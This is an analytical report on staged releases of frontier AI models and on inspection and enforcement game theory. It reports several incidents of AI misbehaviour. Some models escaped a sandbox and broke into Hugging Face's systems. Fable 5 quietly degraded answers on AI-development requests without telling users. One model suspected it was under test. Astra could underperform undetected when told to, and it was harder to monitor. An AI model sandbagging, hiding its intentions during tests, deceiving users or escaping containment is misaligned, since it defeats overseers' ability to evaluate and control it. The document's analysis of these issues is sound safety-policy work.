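The table applies this formula to three window lengths. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy proposal, gives 90 days as an example of how long to let major software developers search their own systems for flaws. The 168-day window is Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | 90 days | 168 days | One year |
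|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 31% | 37% | 38% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 7% | 10% | 11% |

A longer window helps a lot in the first row, but hardly at all once attackers can find a substitute in three months. The developer should therefore find out how fast both groups move before setting the length. It also has to choose the right recipients, because early access for a few large firms does little for the hospitals and small companies that attackers might target instead.

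Commey also compares a defender-first window with three other policies: permanent controlled access, immediate release of downloadable weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate release with few restrictions in 6.8%. Immediate release does better here than in Landolt and colleagues' model partly because withholding a model also delays access for the many defenders outside the selected group and for ordinary users, who benefit from release too.

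Those percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. Almost a fifth of the defender-first wins were near ties. The comparison is good evidence that no single policy is best under all plausible assumptions, but weak evidence about which policy suits a particular AI model.

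### Rival developers

A developer may cut any of these delays short if it fears a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, deploying advanced AI becomes less dangerous with more time spent on safety research, and deploying it with no such research is almost certain to go wrong. Each developer weighs that danger against the chance that the other will deploy first.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises existential risk. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner, so a firm could accept the arguments for waiting and still race.

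Rivals may also misjudge how close the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which any firm's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and firms see each other's internal capabilities only after a lag. A developer that releases in stages may look slower than it is, and its competitors may too.

### Which conclusions hold more widely

Advice about how fast to release an AI capability depends on assumptions about how people learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions can justify waiting for decades, while Gans's can justify releasing to everyone at once to find out what happens. A single capability may need both approaches, because laboratory tests can reveal some of its harms and only widespread use will reveal others. It then makes sense to hold back the uses whose harms are severe and testable, and to release those whose harms are mild, reversible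 and hard to predict.

In several of the models, developers also release too quickly if nobody regulates them. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these models share the assumption that developers bear only part of the harm. The assumption seems reasonable for most large risks, but fear of liability can make firms too cautious. Gans cites research finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

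Conclusions about the order of release are more robust than those about its timing, because they don't require an exact value for the loss from delay, whereas the 12-week and 24-week windows do. Starting with the sectors where the capability could do the least damage makes sense whether people learn from the passage of time or from use, provided those sectors are similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over. Giving defenders access first makes sense if they can act on it before attackers catch up.

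A developer could end the window when defenders have installed their patches or attackers have found a substitute, rather than on a fixed date. Like an adaptive speed limit, this would let the developer respond to events. But defenders who know the window will stay open until they finish have less reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier research on the disclosure of software flaws in which a firm deadline is best because it makes vendors patch sooner. A developer may therefore do better to announce a date and commit to it, with an exception only if attackers get the capability first.

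## How AI developers have staged releases

Leading AI developers released several models in stages in 2026, but they seldom said in advance when a restricted stage would end. Anthropic made wider access depend on better safeguards, and OpenAI promised it "in the coming weeks". These stages lasted from a few days to about two months. In one case the US government intervened three days after a public release, and the developer withdrew the model from everyone.

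### What a developer can limit, and what it can take back

A developer can start with few users and also limit what the model does for them. It can switch off a whole function. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, for example, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A developer can also vary the safeguards, which are the filters and training that make a model refuse harmful requests. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests connected with advanced hacking, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, answered 95%.

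Autonomy matters most for models that operate other software by themselves, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Business customers can restrict Astra to approved websites and applications and require a person to approve consequential actions. OpenAI presents these controls as a way to start with tight limits and loosen them over time. A developer can also release a model in one country, city or product before others.

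A developer that runs the model on its own servers can reverse any of these steps within hours by closing accounts, blocking a function or requiring approval again. This does not undo what the model has already done. For example, an attacker keeps any exploit that the model wrote, and an email that an AI agent sent by mistake stays in the recipient's inbox.

Rivals may also keep part of a model's ability after a pilot ends if they have used distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to distill its models, so it gave Fable 5 a filter that passes suspected attempts to the weaker model. If a rival succeeds anyway, closing the original doesn't affect the copy. Distillation is therefore one of the lasting effects that make a pilot harder to undo than it looks, although a pilot with few users gives rivals fewer outputs to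 train on.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the hardest step to undo. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and train it to stop refusing requests, so the developer can only stop offering the file.

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. At each stage OpenAI could withhold the remaining versions, but it could not take back what it had already published. It also didn't fully control when the full model's capabilities became available, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own replica of it.

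### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use so they could repair their software before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic did not plan to release this model to the public. It intended to develop stronger safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to release models of this strength to everyone later.

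This is close to the early access for defenders that Landolt and colleagues modelled. According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after six weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

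Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 possible flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

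Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress used to be finding flaws and is now people's capacity to check, report and patch them. This is useful to know before a wider release because, if a better AI model speeds up finding flaws far more than fixing them, early access gives defenders a smaller lead than one might infer from the number of flaws found.

Outside reviewers have been less impressed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger for the security company VulnCheck almost five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed and 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws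 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) described a later VulnCheck count, in which reported flaws had risen to 4,866 but fixed flaws had risen only to 217.

The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic updates it irregularly, and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when Garrity counted 202. The ledger also can't include every flaw the partners fixed, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed the ledger's total. These discrepancies are also a fair complaint about the project. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic has released too few details for anyone to check its account, and he disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

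The head start was also short. On June 26, 80 days after the project began, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. OpenAI added its own safeguards, so attackers did not automatically benefit. But a second company had reached a similar level while most of the serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers by late May were probably still unpatched.

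### The release, withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Claude Mythos 5, initially available only to Glasswing partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could therefore give the public the model's general abilities while keeping its dangerous functions in the pilot.

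Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had treated a model of this class as too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Anthropic's May 22 update still said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release, yet it went ahead 18 days later. It had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may well have improved quickly. But the May update did not specify a test result they had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards improved enough to meet Anthropic's standard or Anthropic lowered it.

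The evidence at this gate was good but not conclusive. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It planned to detect them in use and began keeping customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

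Wide use quickly revealed a different kind of problem. At first, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, developers and researchers were furious, and Anthropic soon changed the model so that it told users when it refused or passed on such a request. Anthropic could have asked a few dozen researchers about this practice beforehand. It is less clear whether a pilot among cybersecurity teams would have revealed the problem.

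On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

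The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after 19 days.

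Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

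If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal removed little danger, since an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have known things it left out of the letter. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the pilot was meant to help. Switching off the whole model took hours, but a narrower withdrawal would have required a way to identify foreign nationals, which Anthropic would have had to build before the release.

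Afterwards, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale could let a developer and a government decide before a release which findings would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards.

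Competition changed another of Anthropic's release stages. The company had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge for the model separately until it had more computing capacity. Instead, it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans from July 20. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

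### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order to Anthropic, starting with a limited preview at the government's request. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit said that there were 20 partners and that the government had approved their names. OpenAI itself said that it had shared the list with the government. An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary system under which the government could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

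OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company gains from selling sooner, but its point about defenders doesn't depend on that. The objection is strongest for a model that helps defence more than attack, as OpenAI says Sol does, and weaker for a delay as short as this one, which lasted 13 days until general release on July 9 (Notebookcheck, 2026).

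The preview partly tested whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Twenty partners are enough to reveal common problems. A fault that affects one organisation in ten has an 88% chance of appearing among 20 typical organisations, compared with 2% for a fault that affects one in a thousand. For rare failures, OpenAI relied more on automated attacks against its own safeguards, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, and on a team that fixes newly discovered jailbreaks after release.

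In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still paused some of its training for two weeks. It also held back the largest training runs for later versions until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted one of those runs on August 28.

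The incident happened before any of these models was released to outside users, even though a pilot is usually seen as the first exposure to risk. If a model can attack other computers, the developer's own tests are already a stage that can do damage outside the company.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. Two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying subscribers and developers within days. InfoQ (2026) described that wider rollout as under way later in the month. Even this short wait annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking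 cybersecurity*. The advanced hacking functions went to a small group of testers first.

Anthropic had made a similar split the same week. It made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company continued both product lines in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

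| Model | First stage | Next step | Advanced hacking functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7: about 50 organisations | No public release of this model | Open to all its users |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9: the public | Withdrawn June 12, back July 1 | Blocked, but open to Glasswing partners in Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26: about 20 partners | July 9: general release | Mostly refused, with a version for vetted defenders by August |
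| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1: general release | Fable 5.2 in November | Vetted partners had Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3: selected organisations | Paying users in the following days | A small group of testers first |

For most functions, the stages in the table became shorter over the year or disappeared, but the restricted stage for hacking functions has lasted. In October, Anthropic replaced its single group of partners with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. A security professional can move up a tier, but Anthropic has announced no date on which everyone gets these functions. In Commey's terms, this looks increasingly like permanent controlled access rather than a window that closes.

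### The comparison nobody has

These cases don't show whether staging was the right choice, because nobody observed the alternative. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have done great damage, but thousands of excluded defenders might also have repaired more software than the chosen 50. A summer without serious incidents after Fable 5's return could mean that the safeguards were excellent or that they were unnecessary.

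The early users were not typical either. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others depend on, and OpenAI picked partners it trusted. Most of these have security teams that can act on a list of flaws, so their experience is a poor guide to how a hospital with two technicians would manage. A developer with more suitable applicants than places could learn more by choosing among them at random, then comparing how many flaws the accepted and rejected applicants repaired in the following months. This would measure how much early access helps defenders, but not how much a public release would help attackers.

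### Two products with other kinds of stages

OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September, then extended them to people who pay $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user has connected.

Rationing an expensive service by price is convenient and limits how many people an early fault can hurt, but it doesn't select the users the developer would learn most from. Customers on the most expensive plans probably know more about AI than the average subscriber and may notice sooner when an agent is about to buy the wrong thing, so a trial with them could miss faults that matter for everyone else. OpenAI can suspend the agents at any time, but it may not be able to recover money they have already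 spent.

The driverless-car company Waymo stages its service by place and type of road. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, its second such pause of the year. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

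Waymo could retreat by one stage because it can keep a car off the freeway by planning another route, and the evidence from city driving still applied. Anthropic could not do the same in June because it could not verify who was using Mythos 5. If it had been able to, it could have gone back to offering the model only to its American partners, and the government allowed something like this two weeks later. A developer that wants to be able to go back one stage has to keep the stages technically separate after it has passed them.

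### Who decides, and by what standard

The large developers tie their gates to capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer must add stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

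These conditions are specific enough to distinguish between models. GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the code behind two major browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level. Astra built such attacks against both a browser and an operating system in expert-led tests.

The half of the gate that concerns safeguards is vaguer. OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one of its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still get through at least once in ten tries 59% of the time. The true figure should be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has further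 filters and can close suspicious accounts. Still, the announcement doesn't specify what refusal rate would have stopped the release.

With the June order, an outside body made the decision instead of the developer, which had an interest in a favourable answer. The weakness was that the outside body applied no published standard.

Some developers have gone further and promised to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing mainly that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections.

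Critics reply that Anthropic is helping to create the race it warns about. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

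Anthropic's reason is sound as far as rivals are concerned. A commitment to stop has commitment value only if others respond by slowing down too, and a rival that expects to gain from the pause has no reason to. But a promise to pause also protects a developer from its own reluctance to stop, just as a decision rule fixed in advance made managers less attached to a failing product. That benefit doesn't depend on rivals, and Anthropic gave it up as well. The reversal also makes its future promises less credible, because it abandoned this one as the models were approaching the capabilities it covered.

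OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop some of its work even in a close race. But OpenAI paused after a break-in at another company, when the harm was already public. Stopping because of a worrying test result, before anything had gone wrong, would be harder.

### Models that suspect a test

All these gates rely on early observations of a model's behaviour, but AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). A model that behaves well because it suspects a test resembles the opponent that hides its resistance during the pilot.

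Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if models can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model would misbehave when it mattered, and its tests catch 80% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. If half of the bad models recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests catch only 40%, and a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. If nine in ten recognise them, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

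OpenAI built a test with tempting targets, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging and suggests that OpenAI's training worked, but it would be stronger evidence if Astra could not have hidden its intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could perform below its ability on a test without detection when researchers told it to. Doing this on instruction is weaker evidence of a problem than doing it unprompted, and Astra respected limits better than Sol on most of OpenAI's other measures.

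Real use by a limited group has an advantage here over a laboratory test. When a bank's engineers ask a model to check the bank's own software, the request differs little from those the model will get after general release, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. Good behaviour in such work is therefore better evidence than good behaviour in a test, provided that the work includes some opportunity to do harm, which twenty trusted partners with ordinary tasks may never present.

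## Where and when to use scarce oversight

An AI model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and a company that knows when an inspector will visit can behave well until the inspector leaves. Overseers seldom have enough inspectors to watch everyone all the time. They have to choose where and when to look, knowing that those they watch will learn the pattern and adapt.

### One inspection in two periods

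In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this problem as a game in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel extended the model to any number of violations, which can differ in value. In the simplest version, an inspector can make one inspection, in either of two periods. An inspectee, such as a country bound by an arms treaty, can break the rules once and can see whether the inspector has already come. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if no violation occurs.

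Any predictable plan scores −1, because the inspectee violates in whichever of the two periods the inspector skips.

Suppose instead that the inspector comes in the first period with probability p and otherwise in the second. If the inspectee violates immediately, the inspector averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the inspectee waits, it will violate in the second period only when the inspection is already over, so the inspector averages −p. The inspectee will pick whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making them equal:

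2p − 1 = −p, which gives p = 1/3.

The inspector then averages −1/3. It should come early only a third of the time, because an early inspection leaves the second period unguarded.

The same reasoning applies to longer games. The table uses von Stengel's formulas for ten periods and one possible violation, with the same scores.

| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Inspector's average score |
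|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | −0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | −0.04 |

Even with seven inspections for ten periods, the inspector inspects in the first period less than half the time, because once the inspectee has seen the last inspection, it can safely violate in any period that remains. An inspector with enough staff to inspect in half the periods already avoids most of the loss.

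In practice, an inspector often doesn't know whether it has missed a violation. Von Stengel shows that this doesn't matter here, because the optimal probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. This holds even if some violations are worth more than others, as when a series of thefts finally yields enough nuclear material for a bomb, provided that the penalty rises in proportion to the gain.

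### Committing openly to a random plan

In Dresher's game, the inspector gains by catching a violation, but real inspectors would usually prefer that nobody had broken the rules. Suppose instead that the inspector scores −0.5 for a violation it catches and still scores −1 for one it misses, while the inspectee gains 1 if its violation goes undetected and loses 1 if it is caught.

If the inspector were sure that the inspectee would obey in the first period, it would save its inspection for the second, and the inspectee would then violate in the first. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the inspectee violates often enough in the first period to make an early inspection worthwhile. With these figures, it violates in the first period two thirds of the time, and the inspector's average payoff is −2/3.

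If the inspector publicly commits to using a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to inspect early slightly more than a third of the time, the inspectee does better to obey while an inspection is still possible. It violates only after an early inspection, so the inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 to about 1/3. The inspectee gains about the same as before.

The inspector benefits because it has committed to carrying out inspections even when it expects to find nothing. Game theorists call a game with a leader and a follower a Stackelberg game. The leader's commitment must be credible, so inspectees must be able to check that the wheel is fair and that the inspector obeys it. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards. The defender can safely reveal its probabilities as long as it keeps the next result secret.

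### Spreading out, announcing and concentrating

A random plan doesn't deter anyone if the chance of an inspection is too small. Suppose police have two patrols for ten roads, each driver gains 10 by speeding, and the fine is 30. If the police choose two roads at random and keep the choice secret, a speeding driver expects to pay 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the gain, so everyone speeds on every road. If the police announce the two roads in advance, drivers slow down on those.

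*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) reaches a more general version of this conclusion. It argues that police should reveal their locations when patrols are few, and keep them secret when patrols are plentiful or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies the argument to schools. Pupils who find learning hard will learn more if the teacher tells them what is in the exam, while stronger pupils will study the whole subject if they are told less about it.

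Police can also combine the two approaches by naming five roads and hiding the two patrols among them. A driver who speeds on a named road then expects to pay 12, which is enough to deter them. The table shows on how many of the ten roads drivers obey the limit.

| Plan | 2 patrols, fine of 30 | 4 patrols, fine of 30 | 2 patrols, fine of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide among all ten roads | 0 | 10 | 10 |
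| Announce the exact roads | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Announce five roads and hide among them | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The combined plan resembles a police crackdown, a short period of intense enforcement. According to the Barcelona School of Economics, police in Belgium, the Netherlands and elsewhere publicise the date, time and place of crackdowns in advance. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that randomly chosen crackdowns can be the best use of limited police for a range of objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. Thinner enforcement every day might deter nobody, though crackdowns can look arbitrary because the same offence is risky one day and safe the next.

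A third approach is to concentrate on a few offenders until they comply and then move on. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Mark Kleiman, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) illustrates it with an example. Complying with a rule would cost Al and Bob $10 each. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of complying. So both break the rule, and the enforcer punishes one of them.

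Now the enforcer announces that if both break the rule, it will punish Al. Al is certain to lose $15 by breaking the rule, so he complies. That leaves the enforcer free to punish Bob, so Bob complies too. One available sanction deters both, and the enforcer never has to use it. Extending the order of priority to a third person and a fourth would also work, since nobody wants to be the highest-ranked person who breaks the rule.

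*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) also shows that a group can settle into either high or low rates of violation with the same enforcement capacity. A teacher can deal with one unruly pupil at once, but if eight are unruly, she can hardly deal with any of them. A temporary increase in capacity can therefore have a lasting effect if it continues long enough to bring the group under control.

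The order of priority matters if some people can't be deterred. Suppose complying costs Al $20 instead of $10. If Al is first on the list, he breaks the rule anyway and uses up the only sanction, so Bob can break it safely. If Bob is first, he complies and only Al breaks the rule. An enforcer should therefore start with the people it can deter, who may not be the worst offenders.

The people on the list also have to know they are on it. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes programmes that deliver warnings directly to the people most likely to offend, and quotes an older comparison of deterrence to "a form of advertising". Kleiman cites a probation scheme called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as proof that concentration works in practice. They show that police and courts can run such schemes, but Kleiman helped invent the idea and chose the examples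 himself, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

### Random checks and regular reviews

An overseer of a single company also has to choose when to inspect. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm that wants a reputation for quality and a regulator that can learn the firm's true quality only by inspecting. Inspections inform the regulator and give the firm a reason to keep its quality up.

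If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because its knowledge gradually goes out of date after each inspection until another is worthwhile. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, so the firm never has a safe period to relax.

Random timing makes the regulator's information more uneven. With a 1 in 12 chance of inspection each month, a firm has a 12% chance of going two years without one and a 16% chance of getting one within two months of the last. In the 2018 version of their paper, Varas and colleagues describe a compromise in which the regulator leaves recently inspected firms alone for a while and inspects the others at random.

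The best inspection schedule also depends on the kind of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) finds that periodic inspections are best when effort mainly makes success come sooner, and random inspections are best when effort mainly delays a breakdown. Most safety work is of the second kind, since its purpose is to prevent accidents.

### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

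*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of fixed and moving drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. A pilot at 40 police stations in 2010 was followed by a larger round in 2011 at 183 stations, serving about 30 million people. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, others moved them at random among all three, and a control group held none. Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

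Drivers had little experience of such checks. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven of them. The table shows how night-time accidents and deaths changed relative to the control group during the campaign and the following 90 days. The figures for fixed checkpoints are derived from the paper's estimates.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
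| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | −8%, not significant | −22%, not significant |

In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues attribute the 17% and 25% reductions to rotating checkpoints, but in the detailed results these are the averages for all stations with checkpoints. A typical station had about one night accident a month, so rotating checkpoints prevented roughly one accident every three months.

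There is good evidence that rotating checkpoints prevent more accidents than fixed ones. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths were rarer. The fall in deaths at rotating stations was not quite significant at the 5% level, and the difference in deaths between rotating and fixed stations could easily be due to chance.

Drivers adapted quickly. At fixed sites, police caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed, and they caught fewer per night where they held checkpoints more often. At rotating sites, the number caught stayed steady. Since accidents hardly fell around the fixed sites, many drunk drivers had probably just changed their route.

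Drunk drivers did not simply move to the next road. In the week after the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at each station's second-best place. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the control group. Where checkpoints had stayed on the first road, they still caught 32% fewer on the second, although they had never stopped anyone there before. That effect disappeared after about 39 days. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers already expected police on the second road but much less on the third, so the third was the one they would try.

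They then used a model of how drivers learn to look for the best way to use 20 checkpoints over 120 days.

| What drivers expect at the start | Police announce the campaign | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very short campaign, as in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| A very short campaign, as in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
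| What the police actually do, from long experience | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

When drivers don't believe that enforcement will last, police have to show them that it will, over several months and on several roads. Once drivers know the police's habits, a short, concentrated campaign is enough to show them that enforcement has begun, and the few checkpoints elsewhere keep them from switching to other roads. The trial never created the situation in the last row, and the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting the police is very imprecise, so the direction of the result is more believable than the 97% figure.

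### American rules for testing and auditing AI

The United States has begun to build oversight of AI with few inspectors and few binding powers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government uses classified tests to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before sharing it with trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory licence.

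The 30-day window was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The total delay can exceed 30 days because public release usually comes after the stage with partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

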